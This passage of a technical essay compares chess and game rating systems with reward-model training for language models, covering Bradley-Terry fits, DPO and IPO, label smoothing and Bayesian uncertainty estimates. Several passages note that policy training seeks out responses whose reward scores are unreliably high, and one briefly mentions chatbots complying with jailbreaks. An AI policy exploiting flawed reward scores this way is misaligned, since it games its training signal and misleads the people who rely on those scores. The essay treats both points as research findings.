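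If two clubs never play each other, a prior makes their ratings finite but provides no evidence about which club is stronger. If a children's club and a national squad have the same prior, the fit centres both on zero. The estimate will also look precise. With 50 players in each club and independent standard normal priors, the difference between the clubs' averages has a standard deviation of only 0.2, or about 35 Elo points. That precision comes entirely from the assumption that all 100 players were drawn from the same population.

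### A leaderboard and a reward model's data

Sun and colleagues compare two uses of the Bradley-Terry model in AI, ranking chatbots and training reward models. A public chatbot leaderboard had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. In typical reward-model data, each response appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses have $N/2$ comparisons.

They cite theoretical results on how many random comparisons are needed to estimate $N$ separate scores. The lower bound grows as $N \log N$, roughly the number of comparisons a sorting algorithm needs when every answer is correct. For the best known methods, the number grows as $N \log^3 N$. These rates leave out constant factors, so the last two rows below give only a rough idea of scale. The right-hand column is for an invented data set of 100,000 labelled pairs.

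| | Chatbot leaderboard | Reward-model data |
|---|---|---|
| Items, $N$ | 130 | 200,000 |
| Comparisons | 1.7 million | 100,000 |
| Comparisons per item | 26,000 | 1 |
| $N \ln N$ | 633 | 2.4 million |
| $N (\ln N)^3$ | 15,000 | 364 million |

If each response had its own score, as each player does in Elo, the reward-model data would violate Ford's condition about as badly as possible. The data would consist of 100,000 pairs with no comparisons between them, and one response in each pair would be unbeaten. The fit would predict a 100% chance of winning for the preferred response in each pair, and could give any probability for a comparison between responses from different pairs.

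Longer rankings don't solve this, because all the comparisons from one InstructGPT ranking agree with a single order. The top response still has no losses and the bottom one no wins.

### Why reward models work anyway

A reward model doesn't estimate 200,000 separate scores. Because it computes every score from the response's text, all the comparisons help to determine a single function. In the simplest version, which Sun and colleagues trace to a 1973 paper by Springall, the score is a weighted sum of features, $r = w \cdot \phi$, and

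$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (\phi_1 - \phi_2)\big)$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

Suppose labellers judge 10,000 pairs of cover letters, with each letter appearing in only one pair. In 4,000 pairs, one letter names the employer and the other doesn't, and the pairs are otherwise similar. If labellers prefer the letter that names the employer 70% of the time, the weight on that feature is about 0.85, with a standard error of 0.03. The standard error is small because all 4,000 comparisons help estimate the weight, even though each letter was compared only once.

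Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable neural network's predicted preferences converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that the true reward changes smoothly with the text's embedding, the list of numbers that the network takes as input. It also assumes that labellers rarely see pairs with a nearly certain winner. For such pairs, a small error in the predicted probability means a large error in the gap between the two texts' rewards. An error of one percentage point shifts the gap by 0.04 if the true chance is 50%, but by about 1 if it is 99%.

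The theorem only weakly explains why reward models succeed in practice, because the rate it guarantees depends heavily on the length of the embedding, $d$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks as $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $s$ depends on how well behaved the true reward is. If $s$ is 4 and $d$ is 2,048, a million comparisons shrink the bound by less than 3%. Reward models learn much faster than this, presumably because labellers care about far fewer features than the embedding has dimensions.

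Their experiments used existing reward models as simulated labellers, with 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons and error rates between 5% and 38%. Bradley-Terry reward models did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With more errors, a simpler classifier performed better. It is trained to predict whether each response won its comparison without seeing the other response, much like rating players by their win percentage regardless of their opponents.

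Sun and colleagues also tried the equivalent of matches between clubs, by asking the simulated labeller to compare responses to different prompts. This produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. One reason is that responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so fewer labels are wrong. But the simulated labeller already had a score for every response. A person would have to decide whether a good explanation of vaccines is better than a good cover letter, a question that may not have a stable answer.

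### The infinite gap returns in training

Sharing features removes the infinite ratings only if the model can't fit every label. Butler and Whelan point out that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of logistic regression, where the best-fitting weights are infinite if some set of weights puts every training pair in the order its label gives. No such weights exist with a few features and thousands of disagreeing labellers, but a network with billions of weights can often memorise all the labels, including the wrong ones.

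The logistic loss then keeps falling as the gap grows. If the gap starts at zero and gradient descent adjusts it directly in small steps, reaching a gap of $g$ takes $g + e^g - 1$ units of training, where one unit is a number of steps equal to one divided by the learning rate. A gap of 3 takes 22 units, a gap of 5 takes 152 and a gap of 10 takes about 22,000. The gap never becomes infinite, but its size depends more on how long training lasted than on how strongly people prefer one response.

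Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how a single comparison can distort the fitted scores. Three options have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The third has a 0.27 probability of winning that comparison. If it wins, the fit places it infinitely far above the first, and a policy trained on these scores will always choose it, even though 1,000 comparisons support the first.

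### How a certain preference cancels the penalty

Policy training normally includes the KL penalty described earlier, which keeps the policy near its starting point. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that infinite gaps cancel it. For two responses with reward gap $g$, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ satisfies

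$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\, e^{g/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model produces both responses equally often, and 80% of people prefer the first. The true gap is 1.39, so with $\beta = 5$ the policy should choose the first response 57% of the time. But with only one label, the observed preference is 100% for whichever response won. If the fit matches that rate exactly, $g$ is infinite and the policy never produces the losing response, however large $\beta$ is.

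Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this is mainly a problem for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO defines the reward gap between two responses as $\beta$ times the change in their log-odds from the starting model. The logistic loss keeps increasing this gap, which moves the policy further from the starting model. A separate reward model's scores usually don't grow towards infinity because its developers regularise it. It therefore doesn't fit the labels perfectly, which helps keep the penalty effective.

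Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets a finite target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the change in log-odds and penalises the squared distance from it. If the first response always wins and the policy starts at 50–50, IPO trains the policy to choose that response 62% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 52% with $\beta = 5$. DPO moves the policy toward 100% in both cases.

They tested this on three options, with each pair compared once and all results consistent with one order. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always chose the option that had won both its comparisons, at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the starting policy when the penalty was strong. The paper's experiments involve only three or four options and no language models.

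IPO removes the infinite gap, but it doesn't solve the problem of groups that are never compared with each other. An appendix to the same paper gives an example in which the data compare only two of three possible responses. The loss then determines only the ratio between those two responses' probabilities, so infinitely many policies are equally good under the loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) found a possibly related problem in practice. After training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, both DPO and IPO models did much worse on unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics. A method with a separate penalty for moving away from the starting model kept its performance.

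### Softer labels

Label smoothing replaces a label of 100% with something like 90%. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, show that with smoothing factor $\epsilon$ the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma(g) + \epsilon\, g$$

The extra term increases with the gap, so the loss is lowest at a finite gap, where $\sigma(g) = 1 - \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that gap is 2.2 after a single win.

In rating terms, smoothing counts each win as nine-tenths of a win and one-tenth of a loss. Unlike methods that add a fixed number of imaginary games, it adds more imaginary losses as the number of real wins grows. The table shows each method's forecasts for two items that have been compared only with each other.

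| Method | After 1 win out of 1 | After 1,000 wins out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 100% | 100% |
| Standard normal priors | 66% | 99.7% |
| Two imaginary draws between the items | 67% | 99.9% |
| Label smoothing, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 90% | 90% |

A prior represents uncertainty about the estimated scores, so its effect fades as evidence accumulates. Smoothing acts as if a fixed share of labels were wrong, however many there are, so it is too confident after one result and too cautious after 1,000. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers doesn't solve the problem either, because an infinite gap between the two scores still fits a single label best.

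Wang and colleagues tested smoothing on reward models that read both responses and predict which is better. On RewardBench, a benchmark unlike the models' training data, smoothing alone raised accuracy from 80.0% to 80.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 78.8% to 79.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Smoothing helped more in their full method, which first trains the model to write pairs of responses. In that method, it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 82.1% to 83.6%, and a smoothing factor of about 0.1 worked best for unfamiliar data.

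The effect on policy training was larger in relative terms. With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained with the ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model won 6.8% of comparisons against a reference system, and policies trained with the smoothed model won 8.8%. Accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, so it can miss an improvement in the size of the gap between them.

Zhu and colleagues instead soften the labels gradually. After each pass through the data, their method moves every label part of the way toward the model's current prediction. The scores for a common pair fit the results before its labels have changed much, while the labels for a rare pair fade toward 50% before its scores have moved far. This is closer to a prior than fixed smoothing is, because the discount depends on the amount of evidence. But the discount also depends on when training stops. In their simplified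 analysis, the scores settle permanently only when the gap is zero for every pair, so training for long enough would erase what the model learned from common pairs too.

They tested the method on reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, using a larger reward model to supply the labels. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the loss on test data kept falling with softened labels. In policy training, the true reward eventually fell with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the one trained on softened labels. The theory requires labels for common pairs to change slowly, but in these experiments they moved 70% of the way to the model's prediction after each pass.

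### Stopping early, penalising weights and asking again

Early stopping is the remedy most like Elo. Elo takes only one step per game, so a newcomer who wins an even game with a $K$ of 32 gains 16 points rather than infinitely many. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, one gradient step over the whole data set gives each item a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. An item with one win from one game therefore stays near zero. The same applies to feature weights in a linear reward model, so the 4,000 informative pairs of cover letters move a weight much further than a single comic strip does.

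One training step is too crude to score items accurately. An item with 600 wins and 400 losses would rank above one with 90 wins and 10 losses, because it has 200 net wins rather than 80. Developers therefore train for longer and stop when the loss on held-out comparisons begins to rise. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, this happened after one or two passes. The same stopping time has to work for both common and rare features, much as a single $K$ has to work for both newcomers and established players.

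A penalty on the squared size of a reward model's weights is the closest counterpart of a normal prior on ratings. For a linear last layer, the two are equivalent, except that the prior applies to features instead of individual responses. A feature with only one comparison keeps a weight near zero, but thousands of comparisons can overcome the penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues credit regularisation of this general kind with making reward models more robust than DPO, but they don't measure how much it contributes. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model with a KL penalty and proves that the optimal gap between scores is finite. This shows that the scores won't grow without limit, but not that a policy can't exploit them.

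Less direct restrictions had mixed results in Wang and colleagues' tests. Freezing some weights in their standard generative reward model raised RewardBench accuracy by 2.6 points for the larger version and lowered it by 2.0 for the smaller one. Adding a text-writing loss to a conventional reward model, which scores one response at a time, raised accuracy by 3.3 points in one case and lowered it by 1.6 in the other.

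The most obvious remedy is to collect more labels for each pair, as a federation might schedule a longer match, but this is expensive. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent labels will be unanimous 52% of the time and five will be unanimous 33% of the time. Even at five times the labelling cost, the best-fitting gap would still be infinite for a third of such pairs.

Reward models pool evidence across pairs, so they may learn more from five labels on different pairs than from five on the same pair. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 300,000 comparisons, each with one fixed label, after random noise had reversed 33.6% of the labels. The relationship its theory predicted still held, though the fit was slightly looser than with clean labels. The version of the theory that accounts for noise requires more comparisons, and the researchers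 suggest that the extra data would let the errors average out. This works only for errors that vary from pair to pair, because each new comparison reinforces a mistake that most labellers share.

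## What should be believed about a newcomer?

A prior keeps an untested player's rating finite, but someone has to choose the prior's centre and width. Glicko usually starts newcomers at 1500 and TrueSkill at 25, both with the wide error bars described earlier. Both systems therefore treat a newcomer as probably average but quite possibly a beginner or a champion.

### Starting values

FIDE sets a newcomer's starting rating by taking the average rating of the newcomer's opponents and adding or subtracting points according to the newcomer's percentage score. ChessBase reported that in March 2024 FIDE added two imaginary opponents rated 1800 to this calculation and counted both games as draws.

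Suppose a newcomer wins their first five games, all against opponents rated 1700. A perfect score doesn't correspond to a definite rating difference, so FIDE's table lists a notional 800 points, which would give the newcomer a rating of 2500. Adding the two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 raises the average opponent's rating to 1729 and makes the newcomer's score 6 out of 7. The table converts that score to 309 points, so the newcomer starts at 2038. By the conversion in the previous section, the two imaginary draws have about the same effect as a prior centred on 1800 with a standard deviation of 246 points.

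FIDE also caps starting ratings at 2200, doesn't publish ratings below 1400, and ignores a newcomer's first event if they lost every game. US Chess, the American federation, uses more background information. It bases a newcomer's starting rating on their rating in another system if they have one, and otherwise on their age.

The best width for a newcomer's prior depends on what the ratings are for. *Paired Comparisons for Games of Chance* (Cowan, 2023) describes a rating system for Duelyst II, an online card game that had previously started players at 1500 with an RD of 200. Cowan tuned the new system on the game's first 1.1 million ranked matches. With a starting standard deviation of 174 points, a few newcomers ranked too high after lucky wins in their first matches. This didn't seem to happen with 122 points, but an even narrower prior would have made the best players play more matches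 to reach their proper place.

Cowan mainly wanted a reliable ranking of the strongest players, and found that the exact width of the prior made little difference to that ranking. The paper also compares how well different systems forecast results, but only for matches in which both players' standard deviations were below 70 points. The comparison therefore doesn't show which prior gives the best forecasts for newcomers.

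### When newcomers keep losing

Herbrich and colleagues found that when new players on Xbox Live consistently lost their first few games, the whole distribution of skills slid below the prior. This can happen because TrueSkill's update rule lowers a losing newcomer's mean much more than it raises the mean of an average established opponent. With the figures used earlier, each such game lowers the total of all players' means by more than 5 points.

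This may have been the right conclusion. If people new to a game are worse than those who have practised it, a mean of 25 is too high for them, and their losses provide the evidence to lower it.

The shift disappeared after Microsoft reset everyone's skill ratings and enforced tighter matchmaking, but that doesn't show that newcomers were as good as everyone else. Right after a reset, all players have the same $\sigma$, so in a two-player game the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. The average then stays at 25 however good or bad the players are.

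### How a wrong start spreads

A starting rating that is wrong by the same amount for everyone does no harm, because forecasts depend only on the differences between players' ratings. Problems arise when players with wrong ratings face players with accurate ones.

*RJR Ratings System* (Honeybun and Yong, 2024) describes how newcomers' low ratings persisted in competitive Scrabble. The game's international association, WESPA, based a newcomer's rating entirely on their first tournament. Many children started at youth events where most opponents had ratings near the minimum of 300, so they received similar ratings. With WESPA's $K$ of 20, a player at 300 would have to win 100 games in a row against equally rated opponents to reach 1300, taking 1,000 points from those opponents. When the children mostly played each other, they only exchanged the few points they already had. Hundreds of players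 were stuck at three-digit ratings long after they had improved, and in several countries ratings bunched near the minimum.

Their opponents lost points too. Karen Richards, who worked on the reform, played a ten-year-old named Madhav Gopal Kamath three times at a 2019 tournament in India and lost twice. His rating was 220 points below hers, but she thought it was at least 400 points too low. She won prize money but lost 11 rating points. If her $K$ was 20, she lost about 20 points in the three games against Kamath. Had his rating been 400 points higher, she would have lost only about 1 point in those games and gained about 8 from the tournament. Her lower rating then makes her slightly underrated when she plays her next opponent.

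The same method could also overrate people. One newcomer who won 11 of 14 games against opponents with an average rating of 1949 received a starting rating of 2352, 80 points above the world number one. The formula used only the percentage of games won, so a one-day event counted as much as a three-day event.

Glicko reduces this leak by taking fewer points from the newcomer's opponent and by correcting the newcomer's rating quickly, so that later opponents soon stop losing points because it is too low. A newcomer rated 1500 whose true strength is 1800 beats an established, correctly rated 1500 opponent 85% of the time. Under Elo with a $K$ of 20, the opponent loses 7 points on average in the first game and the newcomer gains 7. Under Glicko, with RDs of 350 for the newcomer and 50 for the opponent, the opponent loses 3.3 points on average and the newcomer gains 122.

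Honeybun and Yong proposed using Glicko and giving everyone the same starting rating. They expected the change to raise the average player's rating by 50 to 100 points, and young players' ratings by more. But Glicko can't correct a group's starting rating if its members only play each other.

### Evidence from outside the record

Giving every newcomer the same prior ignores what the operator already knows about them. *TrueSkill 2* (Minka, Cleven and Zaykov, 2018) extends TrueSkill to use some of this information, including a player's experience, skill in other modes of the same game, kills, whether they play in a squad and how often they quit. A player who is new to one mode but excellent in another no longer has to start with an average rating.

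The original TrueSkill also assumed that a player was as likely to get worse as to improve. According to the games site Giant Bomb, Microsoft found that the system slightly overestimated the skill of players new to the shooter Halo 5. TrueSkill 2 assumes that players improve as they play more matches and get worse while they are away.

*TrueSkill 2* reports that the new system predicted 68% of Halo 5 results correctly, compared with 52% for TrueSkill. The comparison puts TrueSkill at a disadvantage because Halo 5's matchmaker had used it to pick teams of similar strength, so its forecasts were bound to be little better than a coin flip. The gain also comes from all the additions together, so it doesn't show how much the better treatment of newcomers contributed. Results after the launch are more direct evidence that the ratings improved. Giant Bomb reports that the weakest tenth of players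 went from winning 37% of their matches to winning 50% when the game's casual modes switched to TrueSkill 2.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *QuickSkill*, studied newcomers to a mobile game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. They argue that some outside evidence, such as registration data and results from very different games, reveals little about skill. How a newcomer plays is more informative. Their neural network reads 115 statistics, such as kills and gold collected, at three-minute intervals during a match. It learned from earlier players to predict the rating a newcomer would eventually reach.

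Both TrueSkill and TrueSkill 2 ratings took about 18 games to settle in this setting, so the matchmaker used the network's prediction for a player's first 18 games and the ordinary rating after that. This eliminated more than 20% of the one-sided games among novices. But the network was trained to predict later TrueSkill ratings, so it would also learn any lasting errors in them.

### Every response is a newcomer

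Unlike a chess player, who is a newcomer for only a few weeks, a response usually remains one permanently. During policy training, the language model keeps generating new responses, and the reward model scores each one without any comparisons involving it. If we measured uncertainty by counting games, as Glicko does, nearly every response would have an RD of 350. The scores for a conventional cover letter and a comic strip would look equally uncertain, even though the reward model was trained on thousands of cover letters.

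The uncertainty in a response's score therefore has to depend on how much the training comparisons show about that response's features, regardless of which responses were compared.

Herbrich and colleagues raised this possibility at the end of the TrueSkill paper. They wrote that one could build a ranking function from feature vectors instead of rating individual entities, for example to rank web pages by the words they contain. *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games* (2020) lists click prediction for online advertising among TrueSkill's later uses. The best-known example is adPredictor, which Graepel, Herbrich and two colleagues at Microsoft developed for Bing and presented in 2010.

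adPredictor estimates the chance that someone will click on an advert. It describes each showing of an advert by features such as the search query, the advertiser and the advert itself, and keeps a mean and a standard deviation for each feature's weight. The features then act like a TrueSkill team. Their weights add up, along with some random noise, and the model predicts a click if the total is above zero. After each showing, every weight moves in proportion to its own variance.

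Suppose a well-known advertiser launches a new advert. The advertiser's weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the advert's weight has a standard deviation of 1. The initial prediction is sensible because the advertiser is familiar, but it is uncertain because the advert is new. If someone clicks, the advert's weight moves 100 times as far as the advertiser's.

### Deriving the Bayesian linear head

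The same approach works for a reward model whose last layer computes a weighted sum of features, $r = w \cdot \phi$. A Bayesian linear head keeps a probability distribution over the weights, whereas an ordinary reward model learns one value for each weight. We can derive this distribution in three steps.

Before seeing any comparisons, we give each weight an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. The number $\lambda$ is the prior precision, and a larger $\lambda$ makes weights close to zero more likely.

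Next come the comparisons. For comparison $i$, let $x_i = \phi_i^+ - \phi_i^-$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other. The Bradley-Terry model gives the labeller's choice a probability of $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i)$, so the log-probability of the weights, given all the labels, is

$$\sum_i \log \sigma(w \cdot x_i) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 \;+\; \text{constant}$$

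Finally, we use the Laplace approximation, as in the joint fits of players' ratings. The curvature at the peak gives the precision matrix:

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^\top$$

The weights' covariance matrix is $H^{-1}$, so the earlier formula for the variance of a response's score becomes

$$\text{Var}(r) = \phi^\top H^{-1} \phi$$

No count of games appears in this formula, so it gives an error bar to a response that nobody has ever compared with anything.

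Chess ratings are a special case. If each player has one feature, which is 1 for that player and 0 for everyone else, $H$ is the same curvature matrix as in the joint fit. As in Glicko, evenly matched comparisons are the most informative.

*RewardUQ* gives this formula but omits the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ in its experiments. The factor depends on the current weights, so every change in the weights requires recalculating the whole sum. Without it, $H$ can be updated one comparison at a time. But each comparison then counts as 1 instead of at most 0.25, which makes the error bars at most half as wide for well-studied features and leaves them unchanged for features with no data, so multiplying all the error bars by one constant can't correct them.

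### Two features

Suppose a reward model scores explanations of vaccines using only two features. The first is 1 if the explanation ends with a summary and 0 otherwise. The second is the number of jokes. The prior precision is 1.

Labellers have judged 96 pairs. In each pair, one explanation ended with a summary and the other didn't, and both had the same number of jokes. The labellers had almost no preference, so every $p$ is close to 0.5 and each comparison adds about 0.25 to the first entry of $H$. Together they add 24. None of the pairs differed in the number of jokes, so the second entry stays at its prior value:

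$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.04 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weight for a summary has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the weight for a joke has a standard deviation of 1. The model can now attach an error bar to any explanation or gap:

| What the model scores | Features | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, two jokes | (1, 2) | 0.04 + 4 = 4.04 | 2.01 |
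| No summary, two jokes | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Gap between those two | (1, 0) | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Summary, no jokes | (1, 0) | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Gap between the first and fourth | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 |

As with the two Welsh explanations, the scores of the two explanations with jokes are very uncertain, but the gap between them is precise. The model has good evidence that it hardly matters which of the two the policy writes, but none about whether the policy should tell jokes at all, so the gap in the last row is still uncertain.

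Comparing one funny explanation with a serious one would reduce the uncertainty about every explanation that contains jokes, including those not yet written, whereas a chess result can't reduce the uncertainty about players who haven't joined the club.

### Confident about the wrong thing

Suppose two more explanations both end with a summary and contain no jokes. One is accurate, and the other includes the false claim that vaccines contain tiny robots. Their features are identical, so the model gives them the same score. The difference between their scores also has a standard deviation of zero, which means the model assigns zero probability to either explanation being better.

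The formula has worked correctly, but it measures only uncertainty about the weights and assumes that the features capture everything that matters to labellers. The model has no feature for accuracy, so the result leaves out uncertainty about accuracy's weight. If the model had such a feature, with the same prior and no comparisons, a difference of 1 in accuracy would have given the gap a standard deviation of 1.

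The problem is even worse for an explanation with no summary and no jokes, because its features are (0, 0). Its score is exactly zero, with an error bar of zero, whether it is a clear account of the immune system or a page of random letters. The error bar implies that the score is known exactly, when the features show only that the explanation lacks a summary and jokes.

A real reward model has hundreds or thousands of features, so two different responses will rarely match exactly. But the model can treat them as alike if they are similar in the features that affect the score. A network learns features that help it predict its training labels. If the training data never included false explanations written in a calm, professional style, the network may not have learned to distinguish them from true ones. A strange response can then have nearly the same features as thousands of familiar ones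 and receive a narrow error bar. The comic strip is an easier case, because its format probably makes its features unusual too.

Policy training is likely to find such responses because it searches for text with high scores. Consistent with this, Bai and colleagues found that scores became less reliable as policy training pushed them higher, although they tested the scores themselves, not error bars.

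adPredictor suggests a partial remedy. Each advert has a feature of its own, so a new advert is uncertain even if everything else about it is familiar. We could likewise give every response a private feature, whose weight has a standard deviation of $\tau$ and stands for whatever the shared features miss. The variance of the gap between two new responses then becomes

$$(\phi_1 - \phi_2)^\top H^{-1} (\phi_1 - \phi_2) + 2\tau^2$$

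With $\tau = 0.5$, the gap between the accurate explanation and the one about robots has a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of zero. But the private feature adds the same uncertainty to the gap between two ordinary cover letters, so it doesn't show which responses are strange.

The right size for $\tau$ is also hard to learn from standard preference data, which has one label per pair. If the model predicts a 70% chance for one side and that side wins 70% of such comparisons, there are two possible explanations. Labellers might split 70 to 30 on every pair, which is outcome noise. Or they might all agree on each pair, but the model's features point to the wrong response in 30% of them, which is ignorance. Both produce the same data. Collecting several labels for some of the pairs would distinguish them, since labellers would split within pairs in the first case and agree in the second.

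## How do reward models express doubt, and can their error bars be trusted?

Papers on reward models usually attach one number to a score and call it the uncertainty or the variance. Depending on the method, it may resemble TrueSkill's outcome noise ($\beta$), its estimate uncertainty ($\sigma$) or a mixture of the two:

| Method | Where the number comes from | Closest TrueSkill quantity |
|---|---|---|
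| Ensemble of full models, small heads or adapters | Spread of several models' scores | $\sigma$ |
| Dropout at scoring time | Spread of one model's scores as random parts of it switch off | $\sigma$ |
| Bayesian linear head | Covariance of the last layer's weights | $\sigma$ |
| Mean-and-variance head | A second output, trained on the same comparisons | $\beta$, with a separate value for each response |
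| Calibrated quantiles | A range that covers most ratings in held-out data | $\beta$ and $\sigma$ combined |

None of these methods has an equivalent of $\gamma$, TrueSkill's allowance for drift in skill, so a reward model's error bars don't widen as its labels age.

More comparisons can reduce $\sigma$ but not $\beta$. *RewardUQ* separates the two with a standard formula. Let $p$ be the chance that the first response wins, which differs from one plausible model to another. Then

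$$\text{Var}(\text{result}) = \text{Var}(p) + \text{E}[p(1-p)]$$

The first term is estimate uncertainty and the second is outcome noise. Suppose every member of an ensemble predicts 50% for one pair of responses, while for another pair, half the members predict 10% and half predict 90%. Both pairs have an average prediction of 50% and a total variance of 0.25. All of that variance is noise for the first pair, but for the second, 0.16 is estimate uncertainty and 0.09 is noise.

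### Fitting the same data several times

To build an ensemble, a developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, and sometimes on different random samples of the data. The models should agree on scores that the comparisons determine well and disagree on the rest.

Full language models take a lot of compute to train and a lot of space to store, so developers often share most of the network between ensemble members. One of the ensembles in *RewardUQ* consists of 20 small networks that take the same frozen language model's embeddings as input. Another has eight sets of LoRA adapters (small matrices that modify the language model's weights), and each set has its own output layer.

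The spread is a good estimate of $\sigma$ only if the members could have turned out differently. If they all start from the same language model and training takes them to nearly the same solution, their scores will be close even where the data provide little evidence. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that can hold each member's weights near their random starting values, which work much like a prior. Weights that the comparisons barely affect then stay close to those values, so the members' scores still differ on responses that depend on them.

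Dropout produces a similar spread of scores from one model. It switches off a random part of the network's internal values. Developers usually use it only during training, but here they leave it on and score each response several times. The version in *RewardUQ* uses a model trained with DPO and scores each response under 20 random patterns of dropout. The spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses and which is unrelated to how many comparisons support the score.

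The Bayesian linear head doesn't need repeated fits, because the formula from the previous section gives $\sigma$ directly. But it treats the features as fixed, so $\sigma$ leaves out any doubt about whether they are the right ones.

### A second output for the variance

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* describes a network with two outputs, a mean $\mu$ and the logarithm of a standard deviation $s$. Each response's reward is then a bell curve, and the predicted preference is an average over both responses' curves. Glicko takes the same kind of average over an opponent's possible strengths, so its approximation works here too:

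$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{1 + 3(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/\pi^2}}\right)$$

With a gap of 2 between the means and a standard deviation of 1 for each response, the prediction is 83% instead of 88%.

Training lowers the variances when the label agrees with the means and raises them when it doesn't, because a larger variance moves the prediction towards 50%. Suppose labellers keep comparing the castle-guard explanation of vaccines with the longer, more accurate one, and split 60 to 40. For a given gap between the means, the variances settle where the prediction is 60%, and another 10,000 labels with the same split wouldn't change them. Glicko's prediction formula looks the same, but Glicko also shrinks a player's RD with every informative game, and this network has no such rule.

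The second output, the predicted variance, can also be too small when the model has little relevant training data. If the training data contain no Welsh, no label has taught the network to predict a higher variance for Welsh text. The network computes both the mean and the variance from a response's features, and either can be wrong on unfamiliar text. The predicted variance is therefore not a rating deviation, even though it takes the place of Glicko's rating deviation in the formula.

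### Disagreement that more labels don't remove

Much of the noise that a variance head learns comes from differences between people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. This can include who the labeller is, what instructions they had and what day it was.

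Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value when a response mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 10. On average, mentioning it is worth 1.2 units. But a comparison only records which response the user preferred, so 80% of labels favor the response that omits the grant, and a Bradley-Terry fit scores the one that mentions it 1.39 lower. The standard error of that gap falls from 0.25 after 100 labels to 0.025 after 10,000, even though users still split 80 to 20.

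Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if labellers compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, an option's average chance of being preferred to the others. In the earlier example, B therefore ranked first because it wins 54.75% of its comparisons on average, compared with 52.5% for A, even though people preferred A in both of its pairings.

They propose learning a distribution of possible scores for each response. Comparisons contain some information about the width of that distribution, because a divisive response's win rate depends little on its opponent. Suppose a response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and its opponents have means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5. Under Thurstone's model, it beats the weaker opponent 58% of the time and the stronger one 42% of the time. If its own standard deviation were 0.5, it would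 beat them 92% and 8% of the time. The width therefore acts like a separate $\beta$ for each response, and resembles the consistency that Bertrand and colleagues estimated for each player.

They tested the method on Anthropic's preference data, where labellers chose the more helpful and honest response in some comparisons and the one that didn't go along with a harmful request in others. The reward model's input doesn't show which instruction applied. The learned distributions showed more uncertainty where the two aims conflicted. Penalising that uncertainty made the model much less likely to prefer responses that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. This is a good use for a measure of disagreement, but it wouldn't protect against responses unlike those in the model's training data.

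A bell curve also describes a divided population badly, since it puts most people in the middle. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) instead uses a neural network to assign a density to every possible reward, so the distribution can have two peaks.

### The missing scale

Comparisons can't determine the overall scale of these variances, because doubling every response's mean and standard deviation in Thurstone's model leaves every predicted preference the same. Fang, Han and colleagues state this formally in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) and prove that two yes-or-no questions about each response are enough to fix the scale.

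Suppose we ask many people whether a response is at least acceptable, which we place at $\tau_1 = 0$, and whether it is good, which we place at $\tau_2 = 1$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on the standard bell curve that match the two shares of yes answers. The response's standard deviation and mean are then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 98% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is about 0.5 because people agree more about it.

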